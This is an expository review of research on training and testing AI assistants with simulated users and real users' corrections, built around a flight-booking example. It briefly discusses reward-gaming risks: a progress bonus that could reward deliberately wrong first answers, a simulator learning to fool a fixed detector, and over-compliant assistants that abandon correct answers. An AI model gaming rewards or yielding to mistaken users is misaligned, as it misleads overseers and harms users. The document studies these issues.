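Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 12.5% to 16.5% (from 25 to 33 of 200 problems), and the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%. These gains are modest in absolute terms, although Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5% across tasks. The judge's interactivity rating on writing tasks rose much more, from 62 to 92, but training had rewarded a similar rating.

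In a study that provides stronger evidence, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a document with one of three assistants. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. Training an assistant with a simulated user can therefore help real people, at least when they write short documents.

The trained assistant also asked too many questions. On a set of questions it hadn't trained for, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but also on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4%. One participant in the writing study complained about having to repeat information. A customer who had already written "Friday 16 October" might have the same complaint if asked to clarify the date.

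### A second attempt with no customer

Some training for self-correction leaves out the user entirely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model solve a problem and then gave it a standard message that there might be an error. The message was the same whether or not the solution was right. Their method, SCoRe, uses an automatic checker during training to compare both attempts with the known answer. The reward for the second attempt, apart from a KL penalty, is

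r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number that sets the size of a bonus for progress. With α = 2, the rewards are as follows.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

The researchers added the bonus because ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. For the same reason, they began with a training stage that improved the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. The bonus could in principle encourage a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose, since a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 points and two right answers earn 2. First attempts became more accurate, though, so this doesn't seem to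 have happened.

On 500 held-out mathematics problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right at first and only 41.4% after the message. The trained model went from 60.0% to 64.4%. Training therefore turned an 11.2-point loss between attempts into a 4.4-point gain. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from a fall in the share of problems on which the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one, from 15.8% to 1.4%. The share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

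Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on stored pairs of wrong and right solutions. It became better at correcting the stored mistakes but worse at correcting its own, which had changed during training. Corrections collected in advance, like preference labels, thus become less useful as the model changes.

For the flight, the developer would record two attempts and check each against the stored date of 16 October. The message to try again wouldn't mention the wedding or the date. The model could learn that "next Friday" more often means the later Friday, but it would have no way to find out what this customer meant. (The researchers used only mathematics and programming, where the problem normally contains everything needed to solve it.)

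### Experts who rewrite the first wrong step

Some companies pay people to correct a model's reasoning while it works. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes how a friend did this for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The friend wrote a mathematics question with one definite answer. The model received the answer and tried to produce reasoning that led to it. He marked the first wrong line and rewrote it, and the model continued from there. It usually took up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution.

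In the booking example, the reasoning might begin with the date of the customer's message and continue with the line "next Friday is 9 October". An expert would mark that line and replace it with one that led to the 16th. The record would show where the reasoning went wrong, which neither a preference label nor a failed database check does. The expert would still need to know the right date, and other workers on the platform might reject the question because it has no single definite answer.

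The expert's corrections are live feedback while the expert is working, but the transcript becomes stored data once it enters a dataset. A developer could train a model to imitate the corrected steps, or turn each rejected line and its replacement into a preference pair. With preference pairs, the reward for a step would come from a reward model or from the pair itself, not from the expert.

The selection of questions also affects what the data contain. Other mathematicians had to approve each question, and circe's friend earned nothing if the model solved it quickly. This gave him a reason to look for questions the model would struggle with, so common mistakes on easy questions may be rare in the data. His experience, which circe reports second-hand, may not be typical of other projects.

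### What a generated correction can't supply

The date of 16 October has to come from somewhere in each procedure.

| Procedure | Where the right date comes from | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | Nowhere; the revision can only ask | Replies that an AI judge finds closest to the principles |
| Simulated customer and database check | The hidden instruction | The exact outcome and the required information |
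| Simulated customer and later turns | The goal text | Success, brevity and engagement |
| Second attempt alone | The stored answer, which only the checker uses | A right answer, plus a bonus for fixing a wrong one |
| Expert correction | The answer the expert supplied | Depends on how the developer uses the transcript |

A generated correction draws on the goal text, the conversation so far and what the simulating model learned in training. These sources don't include facts that only the real customer knows, so the simulator may make them up. For example, it may well say that the customer is flying to a wedding, because people often do. This gives the assistant practice in responding to such a reason, but doesn't show whether a particular customer has one.

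An incomplete goal text can also teach an assistant the wrong habit. Suppose the text omits the date, and the simulated customer means the 16th in 95% of conversations, while real customers who use the same words mean it in only 70%. If the right flight is worth 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for delay and annoyance, asking is worth 0.9 with both kinds of customer. Booking the 16th without asking is worth 0.95 in the simulation but only 0.7 with real customers. Training would therefore teach the assistant not to ask, although real customers would be better off if it did.

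Developers can reduce this problem by taking goals from records of real customers' conversations. The simulator can then reproduce what those customers knew and wanted, in about the right proportions. But some wishes arise only during the conversation. A customer who asks for a flight on Friday 16 October might learn that it lands after the last train and decide to travel on Thursday instead. Nothing would prompt a simulator with a fixed goal of 16 October to switch, and a program that checked for that date would count the Thursday flight as a failure.

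The same problem can arise in CollabLLM's writing tasks. The instructions encouraged the simulated user to mention personal preferences, such as short answers in bullet points, but the task score compared the final document with an existing article. If the simulator made up a preference for bullet points and the article had none, an assistant that complied would probably lose points.

Simulated users also do not reliably raise the complaints that their instructions would support. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people and found that the simulated users tended to change course quietly after an agent's mistake.

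### Whether models use the correction they receive

Even a perfect correction is useless if the assistant then repeats its mistake. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task. They compared conversations that began with a complete request to simulated ones that began with an incomplete request and added the details over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the longer conversations (a figure in the paper gives 35%). Most of the loss was in reliability (results varied more between attempts), and a smaller part was in the models' best performance. When a model made a mistake, it usually failed to recover.

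In these conversations, the user was supplying missing information, not necessarily pointing out a mistake. In the booking, the customer's second message does both, rejecting the 9th and giving the date that her first message left unclear. An assistant that had already acted on its first guess would be in the situation where Laban and Hayashi found that models did badly.

In a follow-up, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the earlier explanation. They argue that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user intends. Their method for correcting these misunderstandings substantially reduced the performance loss across several models. If they are right, an assistant could improve a good deal without getting better at the underlying task, for example by recognizing that "the 16th" replaces the earlier date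 rather than adding a second trip.

Explicit feedback helps, but models don't always make full use of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it raised the share of faults fixed by 9 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, with smaller models gaining most. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that when one model attempted a problem and another gave it feedback, the first often failed to incorporate the feedback fully. The researchers ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations, but didn't find the cause. Changing how they sampled the answers helped only modestly. They suggest further training to make the solving model more receptive and the feedback more useful.

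Training a model to be more receptive to correction could also make it too willing to give way. In the SCoRe experiments, the original Gemini model abandoned many right answers after being told only that they might be wrong. Suppose the assistant had correctly booked a flight for the 16th, but the customer looked at the wrong week in her calendar and complained that the 16th was a Thursday. A compliant assistant would rebook the flight, while a better one would tell her that the 16th is a Friday and ask whether she still wanted to change it. Developers who simulate corrections therefore need to include some mistaken ones and reward the assistant for checking them.

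## Comparisons of simulated users with real people

An assistant can practice handling complaints with a simulated customer, but only a comparison with people can show whether real customers complain the same way. Several research groups made such comparisons in 2026, and their results depend a good deal on the task and which model plays the user.

### People and simulators on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 crowdworkers in the United States. The crowdworkers read an instruction describing a customer, played that customer in a chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups covered the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, for 495 conversations in total. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks with the same agent.

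They summarised the results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four of these describe what the customer writes, and each combines several simple measures, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

2 min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For instance, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

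The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeded with simulated customers and with real ones. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, measured the gap between the two success rates in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the average gap was 0.119, so the score is (1 − 0.119) × 100 = 88.1. The sixth score applies the same formula to the average difference between the model's survey ratings and people's.

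| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | One group of people against another |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Amount and timing of information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest total of the 31 models. More capable models weren't reliably closer to people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Within OpenAI's series, however, stronger models tended to score higher.

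Simulated customers also made the agent's work easier. In one return task, a person answered a request for name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so its failure rate was about two-fifths lower with the most favourable simulator than with people.

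### What customers do after a mistake

In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The person playing the customer said so, answered the next request for confirmation with only "No", and then wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o played the same customer, the agent pointed out that a reservation didn't match the trip the customer had described. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one, but still told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation.

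Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when simulating customers, changed course or proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. People were more likely to accuse the agent of something. An agent trained only with customers simulated by GPT-4o would get little practice with blunt refusals, and it might learn that customers will approve almost any change.

These percentages are weaker evidence than the example suggests. A program counted phrases such as "instead" and "on second thought" in all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The researchers also chose the examples to illustrate the pattern, which isn't universal. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini changed course in 8% of its messages and people in 12%. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1 used such phrases about as often as people did overall, which is why their scores for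 reactions to errors are so high.

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person had mixed results. On the same 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of emotional messages, which had matched the human 1.3%, fell to 0.7%, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

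### Satisfaction and success

Simulated users can also supply ratings, but these were too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations that people had rated. Its average was 1.11 points higher on a three-point question about whether the agent seemed human (more than half the scale's length) and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

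If GPT-5.1 added the same amount to every rating, a developer could still use it to compare two agents, because the difference between their ratings would stay the same. Average ratings can't show whether it did. A model that rates nearly every agent as pleasant may be unable to rate a better one much higher.

The automatic check of the database often disagreed with people's judgments. When a conversation failed the check, people judged it a success 70.6% of the time. When it passed, they judged it a failure or only a partial success 33% of the time. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same whether conversations passed or failed.

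Some of this disagreement is harmless. The survey had a separate answer for requests the agent refused because of company policy, and 81% of the conversations where people chose it had passed the check. A correct refusal is a success for the airline even if the customer doesn't get a refund. Participants could also be wrong about what the agent had done. For example, someone who was told that a bag had been added to the booking may report a success even though the agent added it to the wrong passenger. But a developer who trains on the check alone gets almost no information about how customers experience the conversation.

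The participants were crowdworkers paid to play customers who wanted a flight, and a wrong booking didn't affect them. An actual customer might check the date more carefully, become angrier or leave. The score of 92.7 therefore measures how closely groups of crowdworkers resemble each other when they act out the same instructions.

An AI judge, GPT-5, also screened the participants' conversations and removed those that didn't follow the role well enough. On a test sample, it rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that one researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject curt or careless participants, the remaining people were more cooperative than the original group, and the index understates the true gap between people and simulators.

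### When users disagree with the assistant

Conversations that people started for their own reasons avoid the problem of role-play. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used such conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. In each one, the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. A simulator received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one. An AI judge classified a message as pushback if it doubted or rejected what the assistant had said, or if it insisted on the user's position.

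Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Three other simulators were closer to real users in how much more often they pushed back after challenges than after endorsements.

| Simulator | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference | Real users' difference in the same conversations |
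|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points | 11.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points | 12.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points | 11.8 points |

All three objected far more often than people in both situations. The Claude results also come from only about 200 conversations. (A fourth simulator, Claude Haiku 4.5, objected less often than people, but the sample was too small to tell whether its difference resembled theirs or Luna's.)

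Luna objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. It pushed back after 58.1% of endorsements that a judge considered incorrect and 16.2% of those the judge considered correct. Real users pushed back after 12.2% of incorrect endorsements and 7.2% of correct ones. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

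A developer might welcome a simulated user who catches more errors, but training on its objections would mislead an assistant about how often real users' objections are justified. If the assistant's challenges are right 80% of the time, Huang's figures imply that about 24% of real users' objections to those challenges would be justified, compared with 37% of Luna's. An assistant trained on Luna's objections would therefore have more reason to give way than it should have with people.

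Luna's apparent indifference to being challenged is less certain than its sensitivity to errors. After 21.2% of challenges, Luna claimed that the assistant had misread the request, using phrases such as "I meant", compared with 5.7% for real users. The judge didn't count these messages as pushback, but an AI reader examined 40 of them and found that about half insisted on the original request in other words. Counting half of such messages as pushback reduces the gap between Luna and real users from 12 points to about 5, and counting all of them removes it. Luna's sensitivity to errors remained under every definition Huang tried.

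The study had no human labels made under its own definitions, and the model that judged correctness came from the same family as Luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample of the challenges instead, real users also objected more to incorrect ones (27% against 14%), though the difference was still larger for Luna (50% against 25%).

Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations made it object less often but no more selectively. Another prompt told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. With this prompt, a challenge raised Luna's rate of pushback by about as much as it did for real users. But the prompt named what the study was measuring, and Luna still disputed 52% of the challenges judged incorrect.

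### Simulated students and readers

A similar problem affects simulated students, which developers use to train and test AI tutors. A student who answers 182 − 125 with 63 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Advice about borrowing addresses that misconception, but advice about place value might not.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave simulated students a wrong answer to defend and then one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misdirected feedback addressed another plausible one, and generic feedback mentioned only that the answer was wrong. They measured how selectively the student changed to the right answer:

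F(targeted) − [F(misdirected) + F(generic)] / 2

where F is the share of students who changed. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B changed to the right answer 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, which gives a score of only 0.02. The seven models in the study all scored between 0 and 0.14. Stronger models were usually less selective, because they could solve the problem themselves as soon as anyone objected.

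A tutor that misdiagnosed every error would therefore look almost as good with these simulated students as one that diagnosed them correctly. Developers can reduce the problem by training on examples of selective behaviour, which raised one small model's score by 0.555 on arithmetic and by 0.25 on a set of real exam questions.

The study didn't test real students, however. A child who hears only that 63 is wrong might check the sum and find the mistake, so the ideal score for a realistic student is probably below 1. The models also had to infer the misconception from the wrong answer, but that doesn't fully explain the result. In a further test, several wrote out convincing mistaken reasoning and then abandoned it at the first correction.

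Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, had human results for comparison from an earlier experiment called Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer to a question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, when it began with a confident phrase such as "I'm certain it's", compared with 6% to 15% of the time when it began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure it's".

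In the more controlled of two tests with language models, the best model, Mistral Small, relied on answers at rates that differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. For college mathematics with confident wording, people relied on the answer 90% of the time and Mistral Small did so 43% of the time. Its error on differences between subjects was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points from assuming no differences. Repeating the experiment with new people would probably have given an error of about 3.5 points.

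The models did reproduce the most obvious result, generally relying more on confident answers. An interface designer could have learned from them that confident wording matters, but would have had a poor idea of how much. Varying the simulated person's background brought one model's average rates closer to people's but made its errors about subjects worse. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, and Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which questions went with which phrases, so newer models or an exact repeat might do better.

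### Models trained to imitate users

Most of these simulators are assistants instructed to act as users. Their training rewarded clear and cooperative text, which makes it harder for them to write vague requests. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users. They instead trained a model, UserLM, on the user's side of real conversations.

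When UserLM played the user in programming and mathematics conversations, GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The older simulators may have been too easy, but the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, because an assistant also fails when the simulated user never mentions part of the task. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the agent did worse with UserLM than with people, which they attributed to UserLM's difficulty in following a complicated role. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and its index was only 62.0.

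UserLM did much better at ordinary conversation. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real chats on 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. It measured how often real and simulated users gave feedback, expressed emotion or revealed something about themselves, rather than whether each chat looked realistic. Only 6.7% of UserLM's messages would have had to change category to match the mix of feedback in the real chats. For the other six simulators, the figure was between 25% and 45%, largely because they praised the assistant too much.

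Real users wrote 150 words per conversation, UserLM wrote 90, and GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102. But UserLM had an advantage because some of the real chats came from WildChat, the collection it was trained on. It failed to reproduce some differences between topics, such as people expressing sadness more often when they write songs and poems.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a user simulator, UserLM-2.0, to write naturally while staying on task. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards for conveying the whole request and for being classified by a small model as a real user rather than a simulated one. They counted a conversation as valid if it ended properly, avoided basic faults, conveyed at least 80% of the request, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

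| User | Valid conversations | Cost of 100 valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions | 6.7% | $205.20 |
| UserLM | 13.0% | $0.16 |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 14.1% | $2.14 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 46.2% | $0.11 |
| Real users | 80.2% | – |

Cost is a strong argument for trained simulators. If a crowdworker took ten minutes per conversation and earned $12 an hour, 100 conversations would cost $200 in wages, about as much as 100 valid ones from GPT-5.6 Sol. UserLM-2.0 could produce 100 valid conversations from the same list of requests for every new version of an assistant, at almost no cost.

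Its 46.2% is generous in some respects. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average probability of only 9.4% of being real. That figure was 25.3% before reinforcement learning, so the training made the model easier for this detector to recognise. When a request had seven parts, only 13% of conversations were valid. Gul and colleagues also trained and tested the model only on chats with one assistant and no tools, so it may not help with a task like the airline's.

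The training also showed over-optimisation. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to write longer messages in fewer turns, which fooled that detector but not new ones. Only 11.3% of its conversations then passed as human, compared with 42.0% for a version trained without a reward for naturalness. Retraining the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest messages largely solved this. The retraining could use old conversations from real people because the standard, how people had written in WildChat, didn't change.

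AI judges are a poor way to check whether a simulated user is realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model gave simulated users a higher average score (0.851) than the reference conversations (0.772), partly because its criteria favoured longer exchanges. *TRACER* (2026), which trains simulated customers, reports that a lack of typing errors, fillers and unfinished sentences revealed Gemini and Doubao models as simulated in 94% to 99% of cases. Typing errors are easy to add, but they don't make a simulated customer behave more realistically, for example by objecting to the wrong reservation.

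### Which uses the evidence supports

Simulated users are good for finding obvious faults. If an agent books the wrong flight for a polite simulated customer who gives every detail at once, it will probably do so for real customers too. Developers need to read the failed conversations, because the simulator may have caused the error, for example by leaving out the date. Success with an easy simulated customer is much weaker evidence of how the agent will do with real ones, and developers have to ask real customers to find out how many will be satisfied.

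Using simulated users to rank systems is riskier, because the simulator's errors may help some systems more than others. Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of customers who give complete information at the start and 50% of those who don't, while agent B succeeds with 72% and 66%. If three-quarters of simulated customers give complete information, A wins by 72.5% to 70.5%. If only 30% of real customers do, B wins by 67.8% to 59%.

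Zhou and colleagues had people talk to only one agent, so their study doesn't show how often such reversals happen. They recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check the ranking. With 150 human conversations per agent and success rates near 64%, the difference between two agents has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. A check of this size could reveal a large ranking error but couldn't confirm a three-point lead.

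The evidence is weakest on training. Practice with a simulated user made CollabLLM's assistant more useful to real people, but none of the comparisons here trained one assistant on simulated corrections and another on real ones. Simulated corrections are easiest to justify when the right answer comes from a reliable record, such as a flight date from a past booking, and the simulator only has to put it into words. They are a doubtful way to teach an assistant when to give in to a user's objections, because simulators' objections follow the facts more closely than people's do. Simulated satisfaction is an even worse reward, because the assistant would learn to please simulated users, who are too easily satisfied.

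## Evidence from real conversations and deployed systems

Unlike simulated users, real users complain without being instructed to, and some have let researchers keep logs of their conversations. WildChat, for example, offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for the conversations. Researchers can use such logs to test what a real correction adds. Companies' accounts of their own failures describe what happens when they act on users' reactions.

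### How often people correct a chatbot

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in more than a million WildChat conversations. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. In another 27%, the user tried again with a clarification or a hint about what was missing. A further 5% repeated the request without adding anything, and 1% praised the answer. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were attempts to get a better answer by explaining what the user wanted. Users in long conversations are therefore mostly trying to get a better answer, and they rarely say so when they get one.

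Recognising a complaint automatically is harder than these figures suggest. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the paper also reports higher accuracy for sorting messages into three groups than into two, which can't be right if the two groups simply merge the three. But a developer who collects complaints this way will probably miss many of them and train on many messages that aren't complaints.

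### What a complaint adds to a second attempt

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model repair its answer. They took 500 difficult questions about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 that they assumed were right. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all. One version swapped a cause with its effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a condition (for example, an installation would go ahead only if the user was not an administrator). Gemini also wrote a complaint about each error.

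Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised every faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro received a description of the right fix and checked whether each revision had applied it. A repeat of the test used 1,000 complaints that real users had made about real answers.

| Faults resolved | Larger model, no complaint | Larger model, with complaint | Smaller model, no complaint | Smaller model, with complaint |
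|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

For the smaller model on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% without the complaint and 77.9% with it, but its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. The tables are probably right, since their averages match the results for the four kinds of error. In both versions, the complaint raised the result by more than 30 percentage points.

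The smaller model gained more percentage points, but the larger one made better use of the complaints. With real complaints, the share of faults left unresolved fell from 30% to 11% for the larger model, or nearly two-thirds, and from 74% to 47% for the smaller one, or just over a third. The larger model also resolved more faults without complaints than the smaller one did with them. A better model can therefore replace some live feedback, because it finds more of its own mistakes when it rereads an answer.

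The researchers also varied how much the complaint contained, using 400 of the planted errors for each of the two weaker kinds.

| Content of the complaint | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, a bare "wrong" produced only about a third as much improvement as a full correction. A thumbs-down contains no more information than a bare "wrong". For one type of error, swapping cause and effect, the larger model did worse after a bare "wrong" than after no complaint (79.6% against 84.8%), though with about 100 cases this may be chance.

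The planted errors flatter the complaints in one respect. The model that wrote them had made the errors itself, so it always knew exactly what was wrong. A real user may be mistaken, vague or unaware of the most serious fault. The errors themselves were mostly sound, since human annotators confirmed that 92% of a sample of 64 answers really had become wrong. (In creative writing the figure was only 59%, so the main results leave that category out.)

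The results also leave out more than half of the real complaints. Gemini 3 Flash, which filtered out personal requests like the one for vegan pasta, kept only 47.9%.

It was also hard to tell whether a revision had dealt with a real complaint. The researchers compared the AI checker's verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

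Kappa between people and the checker was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. If both called 80% of revisions successful, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they actually agreed about 76% of the time.

Random mistakes by the checker would tend to hide a difference between the two kinds of revision rather than create one. Bias is a bigger concern. The checker looked for a response to the complaint, so it could favour a revision that visibly responded to it even if the user was wrong. The planted errors are therefore better evidence that an accurate correction helps. The real complaints make it likely that the benefit isn't limited to invented ones, but the size of the gain, 19 points for the larger model and 27 for the smaller, is uncertain.

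### Why a judge may prefer the uncorrected answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues next had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint, which is how AI judges usually compare answers. For real complaints, it preferred the larger model's revision made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one made with feedback in 32.5%, and called the rest ties.

This isn't necessarily a mistake when both revisions fix the fault, because the one made without feedback may be better in other ways. So the researchers looked at just the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault.

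| Cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault | Number of cases | Judge preferred that revision |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 274 | 54.0% |

The same AI model had checked the repairs. When it could see what the user had complained about, it accepted only one of the two revisions as a repair, but without that information it often chose the other.

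When an answer and its copy differed only by a planted error, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the original at least 96% of the time. But the revisions differed in many ways at once. Those written without a complaint contained more changes to tone, length and formatting, and fewer to facts or logic. A missing condition in a database command is easy to overlook when the faulty answer is also tidier.

The judge also tended to miss errors that a similar model couldn't find. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by the smaller model, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors that had been fixed without the user's complaint, but only 72.2% of the time for those that had been fixed only with it. An AI judge is thus least reliable on the errors where a person's correction helps most. If a developer used its judgments as the reward, training could push a model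 away from changes that users had asked for.

The 34% figure for real complaints depends on the checker whose verdicts agreed poorly with people's, so some of the repairs it counted may not have been real. The 54.6% figure for planted errors is more reliable but still poor. People might not do much better, though. The researchers tried having annotators compare the revisions, but found it too difficult because the answers were long and required specialist knowledge. Even a careful rater reading the code may not notice that it deletes every account, which the user knows from having run it.

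### Training on users' complaints

These experiments only revised answers and did not train a model on the complaints. Training is harder because the complaints have to improve answers to people who haven't complained yet.

Liu and colleagues had found earlier that complaints about a model's answers were of limited use in improving them. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies to each request whose original answer had drawn a complaint, one using that answer and the complaint, and the other using only the request. A reward model preferred the reply that used the complaint in only 19% of comparisons when it scored the replies against the request, and in 48% when it also received the complaint.

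Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this result to the kind of biased judging they found. That explains the 19% better than the 48%, because the reward model had the user's complaint in the 48% case. The comparisons also differed, since both versions in the later study were repairs of the same faulty answer, whereas Liu and colleagues compared a repair with an answer written from scratch by a much stronger model than the one that wrote the original. Starting again may be better than repairing a poor answer, even for someone who has read the complaint.

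Liu and colleagues then trained two small language models on 20,000 replies of each kind. They had GPT-4 grade the models' answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests from real users.

| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, fresh replies | MT-Bench, replies using complaints | WildBench, fresh replies | WildBench, replies using complaints |
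|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions in three of four cases and worsened them on the long requests in all four. Vicuna ended up below its original WildBench score of 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that results on the long requests may have worsened because WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely.

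The pasta recipe shows how this could happen. A developer trains the model to answer the user's first message, a request for a pasta recipe, with the vegan version. The model never receives the later message that explains the change, so it learns to answer requests for pasta with vegan recipes. Liu and colleagues left the question of whose preferences to follow for later work and, unlike Don-Yehiya and colleagues, didn't set aside personal complaints.

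Jin and colleagues dealt with this by summarising each user's preferences from earlier conversations and including the summary in training, so that a model could learn to suggest vegan recipes to people who had asked for them before. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite answers in response to users' follow-up messages, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites to the originals.

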